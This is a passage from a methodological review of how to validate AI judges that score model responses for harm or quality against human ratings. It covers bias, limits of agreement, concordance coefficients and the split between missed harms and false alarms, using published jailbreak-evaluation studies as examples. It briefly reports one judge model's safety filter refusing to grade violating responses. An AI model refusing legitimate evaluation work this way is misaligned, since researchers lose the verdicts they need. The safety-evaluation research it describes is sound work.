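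In the results by subject, correlation was a poor indicator of the size of the errors. Qwen had its highest correlation, 0.678, on factual questions, but its mean absolute error there was 19.5. On instruction following, its correlation was only 0.154, but its error was 16.4, the lowest of the five categories. Disagreement among the nine human raters explains little of this, since their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is unusually high for open-ended text. Both judges are small and dated, so the size of their bias doesn't indicate how biased current models are.

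Other judges score too low. Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, compared GPT-4o with a human expert on 557 answers from a postgraduate medical course. GPT-4o's marks were 1.34 points lower than the expert's on a 10-point scale, and it was especially unlikely to award full marks. Evaluators therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for each judge.

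In safety research, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, published an early comparison that included bias. A jailbreak is a way of rewording or disguising a request to get past a model's safety training. Five people rated 1,361 responses to such requests from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the median rating to a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared it with the scores of nine automated evaluators, seven of which appear here:

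| Evaluator | Bias | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching for refusals | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| PAIR | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI moderation API | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT, written criteria | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

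The rank correlation measures how well each evaluator ordered the jailbreak methods by effectiveness against one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, not how well it ordered individual responses. Most older evaluators overstated harm because they gave credit to any answer that was not a refusal, even a useless one.

Souly and colleagues describe their two evaluators as having almost no bias, which is correct on average. But their other figures show a proportional bias in the fine-tuned version. It gave an average of 0.035 to responses that humans scored 0. Its mean absolute error was 0.244 on the remaining responses and 0.084 overall, so the remaining responses must make up about 23% of the sample. For the overall bias to be −0.023, the evaluator must have scored them about 0.21 too low on average. The same calculation gives about 0.07 too low for the version with written criteria. The fine-tuned version,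 which had the highest rank correlation, therefore underscored harmful responses by about three times as much as the other version. Some underscoring is to be expected on a scale that stops at 1, but both versions used that scale.

The version with written criteria originally used GPT-4o-mini. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) ran the criteria with three newer but small models, and the mean absolute error on StrongREJECT's human-labelled responses rose from 0.077 to between 0.24 and 0.39. The paper also tested responses from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark whose human labels are 0 for a refusal and 1 for a substantive harmful answer. One model, Ministral 3 8B, gave plain refusals an average of about 0.40 and substantive answers 0.39, so its average score did not distinguish between them. The StrongREJECT formula gives zero to any response the judge marks as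 a refusal, which suggests that the small models often failed to recognise refusals. Davis and colleagues used these criteria as a baseline for their own method, and may have spent less effort on making them work.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 596 HarmBench responses in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report. Three people had voted on whether each response was harmful, and the votes added up to a score from 0 to 3. With a single set of written criteria, GPT-4.1 had a mean absolute error of 9.8% of the scale (95% interval 8.1% to 11.5%), or about 0.3 of a vote. Prometheus, an older model fine-tuned for grading, had an error of 34.6%.

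When Dev and colleagues had a language model rewrite the criteria in more detail, GPT-4.1's error rose to 43.6%. Three other models had errors between 43.6% and 43.7% with the rewritten criteria. Such similar figures suggest a shared fault, perhaps that each model gave nearly every response the same extreme score. Absolute error can't confirm this because it doesn't show whether a model scored above or below the human ratings. The report's tables and significance tests use absolute error, and bias appears only in appendix charts. Publishing the signed bias at each human score would have made the fault much easier to identify.

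### Modelling the sources of bias

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a regression model better suited to short scales. The model treats each score as a category on an underlying continuous scale and estimates the cutpoints between categories. The categories need not be equally wide.

The simplest version has one term for the type of grader:

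$$\phi_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_i, \qquad \mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{score}_i \le k) = c_k - \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the position of rating $i$ on the underlying scale, $c_k$ is the cutpoint above score $k$, and $G_i$ is +1 for the judge and −1 for a human. The difference between judge and human is therefore $2\beta_1$. Suppose this difference is −1. If a human has a 50% chance of giving a response 7 or more, the judge has a 27% chance. If the human's chance is 95%, the judge's is 87%. A constant shift on the underlying scale therefore affects scores less near the end of the range, as expected on a scale that stops at 10.

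Dubois and colleagues then add further terms. A term for the model that wrote the response lets a researcher compare two models and check the judge in the same analysis. An interaction between grader and model shows whether a judge favours particular models, such as those from its own family. Terms for the question and its interaction with the grader show whether disagreement is concentrated on certain items. The analysis can also include response length, with a separate effect for each grader. If several people and several judges score the responses, a hierarchical version of the analysis estimates both the average difference between the two groups and how strict each grader is.

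The analysis is Bayesian, so it produces a posterior distribution for every term, which is the range of plausible values given the data and the prior assumptions. The posterior shows the direction and size of the bias and how uncertain the estimate is, which a single agreement coefficient does not. Researchers can also use it to simulate new scores and see, for example, how many would reach a threshold of 7.

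One demonstration uses Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient for any number of raters. Alpha was below zero, which on its own would suggest that the graders' scores were useless, but most of the disagreement came from a consistent shift between judge and human scores. The posterior showed a large difference between judge and human and almost no interaction with the questions. When Dubois and colleagues removed the grader effect and simulated the scores again, alpha rose substantially. The paper uses only simulated data, so it shows what the method can detect but doesn't measure any real judge's bias.

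The grader term alone would not reveal a judge like the invented one, because $\beta_1$ could be close to zero. Dubois and colleagues suggest that a researcher may treat the judge and humans as practically equivalent if the whole credible interval for the grader term lies in a narrow range around zero, commonly −0.18 to 0.18 on the model's log-odds scale. That rule has the same weakness as comparing means unless the researcher also checks the interactions or lets the judge's cutpoints differ from the humans'. The range is also a general convention rather than a limit for accepting a judge.

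### When a bias can be subtracted

Developers can largely correct a known, constant bias by subtracting it. If LLaMA's bias in Tiwari's study were the same for all answers, subtracting 23 points from every score would correct its average on similar answers to within about three points, judging by the confidence interval. Developers who only wanted to rank models would not need to subtract anything. But the subtraction would leave the correlation at 0.275, so the corrected scores would still be a poor guide to which answers people preferred.

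Adding or subtracting a constant does not remove a proportional bias. Adding 2 points to each of the invented judge's scores would bring its mean bias to zero, but it would still score responses 9 points too high at a human score of 10 and 12 points too low at 80. With a cut-off of 50, it would still, on average, pass responses that humans score between 50 and 54.

The formula $(j-10)/0.7$ corrects both the shift and the compression, but its accuracy depends on the estimated line. If the researcher used the ordinary regression from the earlier example, with an intercept of 15.6 and a slope of 0.56, a response with a true severity of 80 would receive a corrected score of 90 on average. When only the verdict matters, a simpler correction is to lower the judge's cut-off to 45, the average score it gives to responses that humans score at 50.

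A correction may also fail on new material. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement depended on the model, the prompt and the institution. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores were closer to the human consensus on work produced with Claude models than with GPT models. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) found that GPT-4o's bias in rating search results was larger for queries in dense clusters of similar material than for isolated queries. If the bias differs in this way, one constant will correct some groups too much and others too little. A developer needs to check the correction on each group that the benchmark compares, and estimate it again after any change to the judge or its prompt.

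Even the right correction does not remove random error. Dividing by 0.7 also increases the SD of the invented judge's noise from 6 to about 8.6 points. The corrected scores match the human scores on average at every level of severity, but an individual score can easily be 10 points too high or too low.

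## Limits of agreement: how far one judgment can be from a human's

A judge with no bias can still score one response 15 points too high and the next 15 points too low. Limits of agreement give the interval expected to contain 95% of the differences between the judge's scores and the human's. The interval reflects both bias and scatter, in the units of the rating scale.

### The procedure

The calculation needs one judge score and one human reference score for each response, both on the same scale.

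1. Set the acceptance limit before looking at the scores.
2. Subtract the human score from the judge score for each response: $d_i = j_i - h_i$.
3. Calculate the mean difference $\bar d$, which is the bias, and the standard deviation of the differences, $s$.
4. Calculate the limits of agreement, $\bar d - 1.96\,s$ and $\bar d + 1.96\,s$.
5. Plot each difference against the average of the two scores, with horizontal lines at the bias and at both limits. Check that the points form a level band of roughly constant height, and draw a histogram of the differences to look for skew or long tails.
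6. Compare both limits with the acceptance limit.

Using the factor 1.96 means assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution. Bland and Altman point out that the scores themselves need not follow one, because subtraction removes much of the variation between subjects and leaves mostly measurement error. This helps with harm scores, which often cluster at the safe end of the scale.

For the invented judge, the difference on a response is

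$$d = j - h = 10 - 0.3\,h + \varepsilon$$

and its standard deviation combines the compression of the scale with the noise:

$$s = \sqrt{0.3^2 \times 20^2 + 6^2} = \sqrt{72} \approx 8.5$$

The bias is −2, so the limits are −18.6 and +14.6. A judge with a correlation of 0.92 can therefore score a response almost 19 points below the human score or almost 15 above it. If the intended use requires errors of no more than 10 points, the judge is not accurate enough, because about a quarter of its scores differ from the human score by more than that. If errors of up to 20 points are acceptable, both limits are acceptable for the sample as a whole.

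### When the error depends on severity

Limits for the whole sample describe this judge poorly, because its differences form a sloping band. The usual remedy is to let the limits slope too. The researcher fits one line to the differences and a second line to the absolute residuals, which are the distances of the points from the first line. The second line shows whether the scatter grows with the score. MedCalc's *Bland–Altman Plot*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, gives the resulting limits as

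$$\mathrm{LoA}(A) = (b_0 \pm 2.46\,c_0) + (b_1 \pm 2.46\,c_1)\,A$$

where $A$ is the average of the two scores, $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the intercept and slope of the first line, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are those of the second. The factor 2.46 is $1.96 \times \sqrt{\pi/2}$, which turns an average absolute residual into 1.96 standard deviations. The invented judge's noise is the same everywhere, so $c_1$ is zero and only the centre of the interval moves:

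| Average of judge and human score | Fixed limits | Sloping limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −19 to +15 | −7 to +20 |
| 40 | −19 to +15 | −16 to +11 |
| 80 | −19 to +15 | −27 to 0 |

With an acceptance limit of 20 points, a judge that can score the most harmful responses 27 points too low would pass under the fixed limits. Bland and Altman argue that fixed limits should not lead anyone to accept a poor method, because they tend to be too wide when a pattern is too complex for a simple correction. This judge would pass even though the fixed interval is wider here, at 33 points against 27.

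If the scatter grows in proportion to the score, Bland and Altman recommend first taking logarithms of both scores, so that the limits become ratios. In their example, two ways of measuring how fast heart muscle fibres shorten had limits of 0.80 and 1.27, so one method's result could be anywhere from 20% below to 27% above the other's. This remedy rarely suits harm scores, because many responses score zero, which has no logarithm. A ratio also means little unless a score of 40 represents twice as much harm as a score of 20.

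### How many responses the limits require

A different sample of responses would give different limits. Each limit adds an estimated mean to 1.96 times an estimated standard deviation, and for normal differences the errors of the two estimates are independent. The standard error of a limit is therefore approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + 1.96^2\,\frac{s^2}{2n}} \approx s\,\sqrt{\frac{3}{n}}$$

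and its 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way:

| Responses | Margin around each limit | Interval for the invented judge's lower limit of −18.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ± 0.76 SD | −25.1 to −12.2 |
| 50 | ± 0.48 SD | −22.7 to −14.6 |
| 100 | ± 0.34 SD | −21.5 to −15.7 |
| 200 | ± 0.24 SD | −20.7 to −16.6 |

With 20 responses, a researcher could not tell whether the judge's scores may fall as far as 12 points below the human scores or as far as 25 points below. In *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement*, Bland usually recommends 100 subjects and considers 200 better. A small sample can still be enough to reject a method. In the peak flow study, which had 17 people, the lower limit of agreement could have been anywhere between −114 and −45 litres per minute, and even −45 was too far from zero for clinical use.

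Accepting a method requires more data. Lu, Zhong and colleagues, in *Sample Size for Assessing Agreement between Two Methods of Measurement*, compare the acceptance limit with the confidence intervals of the limits of agreement, rather than with the limits themselves. Under this rule, 100 responses would not be enough to show that the invented judge stays within 20 points of a human, because the interval for its lower limit reaches −21.5. A typical sample would need about 440 responses to show this, more than most judge validations use.

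Medical researchers often leave out confidence intervals for their limits of agreement. Andersen and Gerke (2022), in *Assessing Agreement When Agreement Is Hard to Assess*, reviewed 49 studies of a score for calcium in the heart's arteries and found that only one gave these intervals. They trace the omission partly to the 1986 *Lancet* paper, because the journal's editors asked for a shorter treatment of the subject.

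### Scales with few levels

On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge's score and one human rater's score always differ by a whole number, so limits such as −2.1 and +1.8 are hard to interpret. Counting how many responses have each difference is clearer. In the following invented example, a judge and a human have scored 200 responses, most of them fairly safe. The columns show the judge's score minus the human's.

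| Human score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 71 | 24 | 5 | 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| 4 or 5 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 72% |
| All | 4 | 14 | 42 | 104 | 28 | 6 | 2 | 87% |

The bias is only −0.18, and the limits of agreement are −2.1 and +1.8. Overall, 52% of the scores match exactly and 87% are within one point. But the judge scored 28% of the most harmful responses at least two points too low. It errs in opposite directions at the two ends of the scale, which a single pair of limits does not show.

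The share of judgments within one point of the human's can be misleading on such a short scale. A judge that gave every response a 2 would be within one point on 75% of this sample. Researchers should therefore report the share separately for each human score, or at least for the harmful responses.

### Skewed differences

Differences on longer scales can also be far from normally distributed. A judge may match the human closely on most responses but differ greatly on a few, for example when it mistakes a working recipe for a refusal. The researcher can then use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as limits, as Bland and Altman also proposed. This method assumes no particular distribution but needs a large sample. With 100 responses, each limit depends on the two or three most extreme differences at that end.

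The calcium score in Andersen and Gerke's review poses a similar problem, since it is low for most people and very high for a few. Researchers in a third of the studies used logarithms. Some kept simple limits even though their plots showed that the scatter was not constant. Two studies used quantile regression, which estimates a percentile directly as a function of the score, to fit a curve for the 95th percentile of the absolute difference. Andersen and Gerke found that only these two produced limits that fitted the data well. The same method would suit a judge whose errors grow with severity, if several hundred responses were available.

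### Repeated scores and related responses

Researchers sometimes run a judge several times on each response and average the scores. Averaging removes part of the noise, so the limits will be too narrow for a benchmark that runs the judge only once. If the validation averaged $k$ runs and $s_w$ is the standard deviation between runs on the same response, the variance of the differences for a single run is

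$$s_{\text{single}}^2 = s^2 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) s_w^2$$

Bland and Altman made this kind of correction for their peak flow meters, after using each meter twice on every person. With single readings, the standard deviation of the differences between meters was 38.8 litres per minute. Averaging each meter's two readings reduced it to 33.2, and the correction brought it back up to 37.7.

Another problem is that differences between judge and human scores may not be independent when responses share a prompt or come from the same model. If a judge misunderstands a prompt, it may misjudge every answer to it, so five answers to one prompt carry less information than five answers to unrelated prompts. If a sample has 100 responses, five to each of 20 prompts, and the differences within a prompt correlate at 0.5, it estimates the bias only as precisely as 33 independent responses would.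 A method Bland published in 2007 for several observations per individual separates the variance between individuals from the variance within them, and a benchmark designer can treat prompts as the individuals. A simpler way to get confidence intervals that account for this correlation is to resample whole prompts at random, recalculate the limits each time and see how much they vary.

### Published uses on language-model graders

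The clearest recent example comes from education. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6's total marks on 20 handwritten university exams, each marked out of 20, with his or her own. The correlation was 0.97. The mean difference (human minus AI) was −0.68 marks, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and the reported limits of agreement were −2.01 and +0.66. The AI's mark could therefore be about 2 marks above the human's or 0.7 below it. The paper's discussion reverses these directions.

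The reported t value for the bias, −4.18, doesn't fit these figures. A mean of −0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.68 on 20 papers give a t value of about −4.5, and rounding cannot explain the gap. A t value of −4.18 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.73 and limits of −2.11 and +0.75. The small sample matters more than this discrepancy, because it leaves each limit uncertain by about half a mark in either direction.

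AlGhamdi had told the AI to flag any paper within two marks of a grade boundary for human review. This margin works much like an acceptance limit, and the largest likely overmark, 2.01, is almost equal to it. This estimate comes from 20 papers, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.5. AlGhamdi concludes that the system can assist an instructor but should not replace one near grade boundaries. The limits of agreement support this conclusion much better than the correlation does.

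The limits are also probably narrower than they would be if the human and the AI had graded independently. After comparing the two sets of grades, AlGhamdi raised eight human grades on individual items to match the AI's and overrode seven of the AI's, then calculated the statistics on the revised grades. On 15 other papers, whose grades AlGhamdi did not revise, the AI averaged 1.18 marks higher than the human, and the mean absolute error was 1.45 marks, compared with 0.85 for the revised grades.

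Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, compared GPT-4 with human experts in rating how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. They report limits of agreement of about −2.1 and 1.62. They give the bias as 0.28 but describe it as negative, which fits the limits' midpoint of −0.24. GPT-4 gave higher scores on average, so the differences must be human minus GPT-4, and the bias should have a minus sign. On this three-point range, GPT-4's score could therefore be 2.1 points above the human's or 1.6 below it.

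About 62% of the judgments in this collection are 0. GPT-4 cannot score lower than a human score of 0, so for most of the passages it cannot reach the lower limit of agreement, 1.6 points below the human score. A table of exact differences would have described these data better.

A third study, *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, uses Bland–Altman plots in which each point is a search query and the plotted quantity is an agreement coefficient calculated over that query's documents. The limits therefore show how much agreement varies from query to query, not how far a single judgment can be from a human's.

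Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, had four models mark 1,200 exam answers. They describe the limits of agreement in their methods but report the bias without the limits in their results. For the best configuration, which used Gemini 3.0 Pro, the bias was −0.014 marks and the mean absolute error was 0.10. Readers cannot calculate the limits from these two figures, because many small errors can produce the same averages as a few large ones.

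None of the validations of harm scores described so far reports limits of agreement, although calculating them would have required no new ratings.

### Intraclass and concordance coefficients

Many researchers who accept the case against Pearson's correlation report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead. It estimates the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. The absolute-agreement version counts a constant offset between judge and human as error. With one judge score and one human reference score per response, its formula simplifies to

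$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{2\,s_{hj}}{s_h^2 + s_j^2 + \bar d^{\,2} - s^2/n}$$

where $s_h^2$ and $s_j^2$ are the variances of the two sets of scores and $s_{hj}$ is their covariance. The concordance correlation coefficient, which Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, is the same without the last term in the denominator, so the two are almost equal in large samples. For the invented judge, both are about 0.88, slightly below the correlation of 0.92.

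The consistency version of the ICC also drops $\bar d^{\,2}$, so it ignores any constant offset. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues chose it to compare models with humans because a constant offset is easy to subtract. That is reasonable if someone does subtract it. But they compare the best model's 0.888 with 0.949 between human graders, which they calculated using the absolute-agreement version. Only the human figure is penalised for offsets, so the comparison slightly favours the model.

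Even the absolute-agreement version cannot distinguish bias from noise. Suppose one judge always scores 10.4 points too high, while another has no bias but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 10.4. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 20, both judges have a concordance of 0.88. Subtracting 10.4 from the first judge's scores would make them match the human scores exactly, but the second judge would still have limits of agreement of about −20 and +20.

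These coefficients also depend on the spread of the sample, as Pearson's does. The following figures are for the invented judge in three samples with the same mean human score of 40:

| SD of human scores | Pearson correlation | Concordance | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.88 | −18.6 to +14.6 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.74 | −15.1 to +11.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −14.1 to +10.1 |

Concordance falls by almost half in the narrowest sample, even though the judge's scores are slightly closer to the human ones there. The limits of agreement narrow because the judge's compression of the scale causes smaller errors when severity varies less. If the judge's bias and noise were constant, the limits would not change.

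Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used absolute-agreement ICCs to compare six models with 12 people on 150 items from six benchmarks, including ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about social groups. Agreement was highest on a 0 to 5 scale and lowest on a 0 to 10 scale, so the choice of scale also affects the coefficient. Li and colleagues warn that a pooled figure can hide sharp differences between benchmarks. One likely reason is that mixing very different tasks increases the spread of the scores. They also report a normalised mean absolute error, which is easier to interpret because it gives the average error as a share of the scale.

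### Criticisms of the method

Critics have questioned both the plot and its assumptions. Mansournia, Waters and colleagues (2021), in *Bland-Altman methods for comparing methods of measurement and response to criticisms*, reply to papers by Hopkins (2004) and Krouwer (2007). The co-authors include Bland and Altman, who are defending their own method.

Hopkins objected that random error in an instrument can give the plot a false slope. Suppose a judge has no bias but has noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the human scores have no error and a standard deviation of 20. The differences would then rise by about 0.12 points for every point on the horizontal axis. Hopkins preferred to use regression to predict the accurate measurement from the instrument's reading. Krouwer argued that researchers should plot the differences against the reference method's values alone if it is a true reference.

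Mansournia and colleagues answer that Hopkins wrongly used the method to validate a model, when its purpose is to compare two methods of measurement. They add that Hopkins used ordinary regression even though the predictor contained error. They also argue that Krouwer generalised from a narrow and somewhat unrealistic situation.

*The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two measurement methods has negligible measurement errors* (2022) returns to Krouwer's point and sets out when each approach applies. If one method has almost no error, the researcher should regress the differences on that method's measurements. If both have appreciable error, the Bland–Altman method is sound as long as there is no proportional bias and the two methods' errors have equal and constant variances. If those conditions don't hold, at least one method must measure each subject repeatedly, and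 the analysis becomes more complex.

Most judge validations use one to three human raters, whose errors are not negligible. Krouwer's situation, in which those errors are negligible, does occur. In Tiwari's study of answer quality, the nine raters correlated so strongly that the variance between answers was probably more than 200 times the error variance of their mean, so plotting the differences against that mean would have been appropriate. The assumption of equal error variances is harder to meet, since there is no reason to expect a judge and a human rater to be equally noisy.

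The choice of axis often has little effect on the limits. The human scores in the invented judge's data contain no error, so the correct analysis regresses the differences on them. At a human score of 80, this gives limits of −26 and −2, close to the −27 and 0 that the standard plot gives at an average score of 80.

Some readers of a benchmark see only the judge's score and want to know what a human would have given. For a judge score of 66, Hopkins's regression predicts a human score of 74, with a 95% prediction interval from 58 to 89. This interval depends on the mix of severity in the validation sample, so readers can't apply it to a benchmark whose responses are mostly safer or more harmful than those in the sample.

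## Errors in safe/unsafe verdicts and why one agreement score hides them

A judge that labels responses safe or unsafe can miss harms (false negatives) or raise false alarms (false positives). These errors have different consequences, but the usual agreement scores treat them alike.

Suppose two hypothetical judges rate the same 200 responses, of which humans call 100 unsafe and 100 safe. The lenient judge misses 13 unsafe responses and flags one safe response. The strict judge misses one unsafe response and flags 13 safe ones.

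| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87% | 99% |
| Specificity | 99% | 87% |
| Percent agreement | 93% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| F1 score | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Attack success rate (50% by the human reference) | 44% | 56% |

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity ($2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$), differs between these judges by less than 0.01. A benchmark's result would depend heavily on which judge it used, but a reader who saw only the agreement scores could not tell the judges apart.

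### Five names for one coefficient

Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are equal on safe/unsafe labels. Rao and Callison-Burch show that Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient also have the same value. All five reduce to

$$\phi = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(FP+TN)(TP+FP)(FN+TN)}}$$

Phi and the Matthews coefficient have this formula by definition, and Pearson's formula reduces to it when the labels are 1 and 0. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. All safe labels share one average rank and all unsafe labels share another, so ranking only shifts and stretches the labels, which leaves Pearson's correlation unchanged.

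Kendall's tau-b, which compares pairs of responses, also equals phi for safe/unsafe labels. The judge and human agree on the order of a pair if both label the same response unsafe and the other safe. Each such pair contains a true positive and a true negative, so there are $TP\cdot TN$ of them. They disagree on the order if the pair contains a missed harm and a false alarm, which gives $FP\cdot FN$ pairs. Tau-b is the first count minus the second, divided by the geometric mean of the number of pairs in which the human gives the two responses different labels, $(TP+FN)(FP+TN)$, and the number in which the judge does, $(TP+FP)(FN+TN)$.

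The five coefficients differ on graded scores but are equal on safe/unsafe verdicts, so a paper that lists all five at 0.87 has reported one result five times. All five are undefined if the human or the judge gives every response the same label.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both measure agreement among several raters, and on safe/unsafe labels they differ only by a small correction for sample size. The three annotators in *Reading Scene States* labelled 50 responses and had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75. Their alpha would have been less than 0.002 higher.

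### What kappa adds

Cohen's kappa is not identical to phi, but it has the same numerator apart from a factor of 2:

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,(TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN)}{A+B}, \qquad \phi = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{AB}}$$

$$A = (TP+FN)(FN+TN), \qquad B = (TP+FP)(FP+TN)$$

Because $A+B$ is never smaller than $2\sqrt{AB}$, kappa is never further from zero than phi. Subtracting gives $A-B = N(FN-FP)$, so nonzero kappa and phi are equal only when there are as many missed harms as false alarms, which means the judge and the human flag the same share of responses. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting kappa alongside percent agreement because the gap between kappa and phi reflects how far the judge's flagging rate differs from the human's.

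The gap between phi and kappa is a weak signal of imbalance between the two kinds of error. With the 13 missed harms and one false alarm in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, phi is 0.866 and kappa is 0.860, a gap too small to reveal the imbalance. The gap also doesn't show which error is more common, because swapping the numbers of missed harms and false alarms only swaps $A$ and $B$ and leaves the gap unchanged.

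Kappa can also look acceptable when a judge misses a large share of the unsafe responses. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items, 10 of them positive. The judge finds five of the positives, misses the other five and raises no false alarms. Agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.64, which is conventionally called "substantial". If the positive items were unsafe responses, the judge would have passed half of them as safe.

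### What researchers report

Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on language-model judges, none about safety. Eleven mainly concern graded scores, seven concern comparisons between pairs of answers, and only three concern yes/no verdicts. The papers that list several correlations calculate them on graded scores, where the coefficients can differ. The audit therefore offers little evidence that researchers often report the same binary coefficient under several names. It shows more clearly that researchers rarely explain how they handled ties, invalid outputs and cases where the judge declined to decide.

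*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 jailbreak studies and found that their evaluations lacked criteria specific to each harmful request, which led to misleading conclusions about how well the attacks worked. Safety papers also typically rely on one figure to choose a judge. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a study of a jailbreak defence, compared several models with the majority vote of three human experts and chose GPT-4o because it had the highest agreement, 0.983. That figure doesn't show whether the few errors were missed harms or false alarms.

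A third label, such as "borderline" or "cannot assess", makes a single score even harder to interpret. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, the human and the judge can each decline to decide. The researcher gets 71% agreement by dropping those cases, 70% by counting them as negative and 60% by treating them as a third category.

For safety judges, the missing verdicts may also be the most important ones. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, reports that the safety filter in one of its judges, Fanar, disproportionately refused to judge the responses that violated its standards. Dropping those refusals would remove many of the cases that test a judge's sensitivity. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, labels responses without a clear verdict "disputed". Only 465 of its 37,660 responses carry this label, but 365 of them come from two of its 21 ways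 of disguising a request, both involving encoded text. Excluding disputed responses would therefore greatly affect those two categories while barely changing the total.

### Similar agreement, opposite errors

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports the direction of its chosen judge's errors and states that its harmful response rates are slightly too low. For the three other judges tested, it gives only their agreement with humans. The chosen judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 93% of the 200 responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%, Llama Guard 2 on 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%. A researcher who most wanted to avoid missed harms couldn't choose a judge from these figures, because Claude Sonnet 5's 36 errors might all have been false alarms, in which case it would have missed no harmful responses.

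In *Reading Scene States*, all four of the judge's errors were missed harms, even though the judge gave the responses a higher average harm score than the humans did (6.42 against 5.47 on a scale from 1 to 10). A response counts as a successful attack only if its scores for harm, relevance to the request and detail all reach 3. The judge scored detail lower than the humans, which may explain the missed harms. When a verdict combines several scores, bias in one score doesn't determine the direction of the errors.

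*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* needs some reworking before its errors are clear. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the human labels on 234 of 270 responses. It missed 26 harms, so the other 10 disagreements must be false alarms. The paper also gives a precision of 94.4%, from which the rest of the table follows:

$$TP \approx 10 \times \frac{0.944}{1-0.944} \approx 169, \qquad TN \approx 234 - 169 = 65$$

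The judge missed 26 of about 195 unsafe responses and flagged 10 of about 75 safe ones, which is 13% in both cases. The totals are approximate because rounding in the published precision allows between 167 and 170 true positives. The paper's false positive rate of 3.7% is a share of all 270 responses, as is its false negative rate. The paper concludes that the judge is "rarely too strict", but the judge was wrong about safe responses at about the same rate as unsafe ones. The judge's average confidence in its verdicts was 0.99.

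The paper calls its attack success rates lower bounds, which fits this sample, where nearly three quarters of the responses are unsafe. But a judge that has the same error rate on safe and unsafe responses overstates the success rate when fewer than half of the responses are unsafe. The judge's figure for requests phrased in the future tense was 42.8%, which may be too high.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same agreement, 86.7%, for a judge with the opposite fault, too many false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked replies from AI office assistants that remember earlier tasks, looking for violations such as leaking one person's details to another. On 855 replies written with access to memory, it missed two violations and raised 112 false alarms. It often flagged normal office work, and in one case it reported a leak when the assistant gave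 a student his own academic record.

The study's main outcome counts only violations caused by the assistant's memory. The judge agreed with the human annotator on 90.6% of these labels. It caught all 81 violations the annotator found, but it also flagged 80 cases the annotator did not. It therefore found a violation rate of 18.8%, about twice the human figure of 9.5%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe their rates as upper bounds.

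A judge can also do badly on unsafe responses and still have high agreement. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) covers 5,000 decisions about whether a response was harmful in a particular category. Humans found harm in only 146. The judge missed 76 of these and raised 233 false alarms, so it agreed with humans on about 94% of the decisions. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on about 97%.

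| | Agreement | Kappa | Missed harms | False alarms | Share of unsafe missed | Share of safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 93% | 0.86 | 13 | 1 | 12% | 1% |
| *Reading Scene States* | 92% | 0.78 | 4 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 87% | 0.69 | 26 | 10 | 13% | 13% |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | 87% | 0.67 | 2 | 112 | 1% | 17% |
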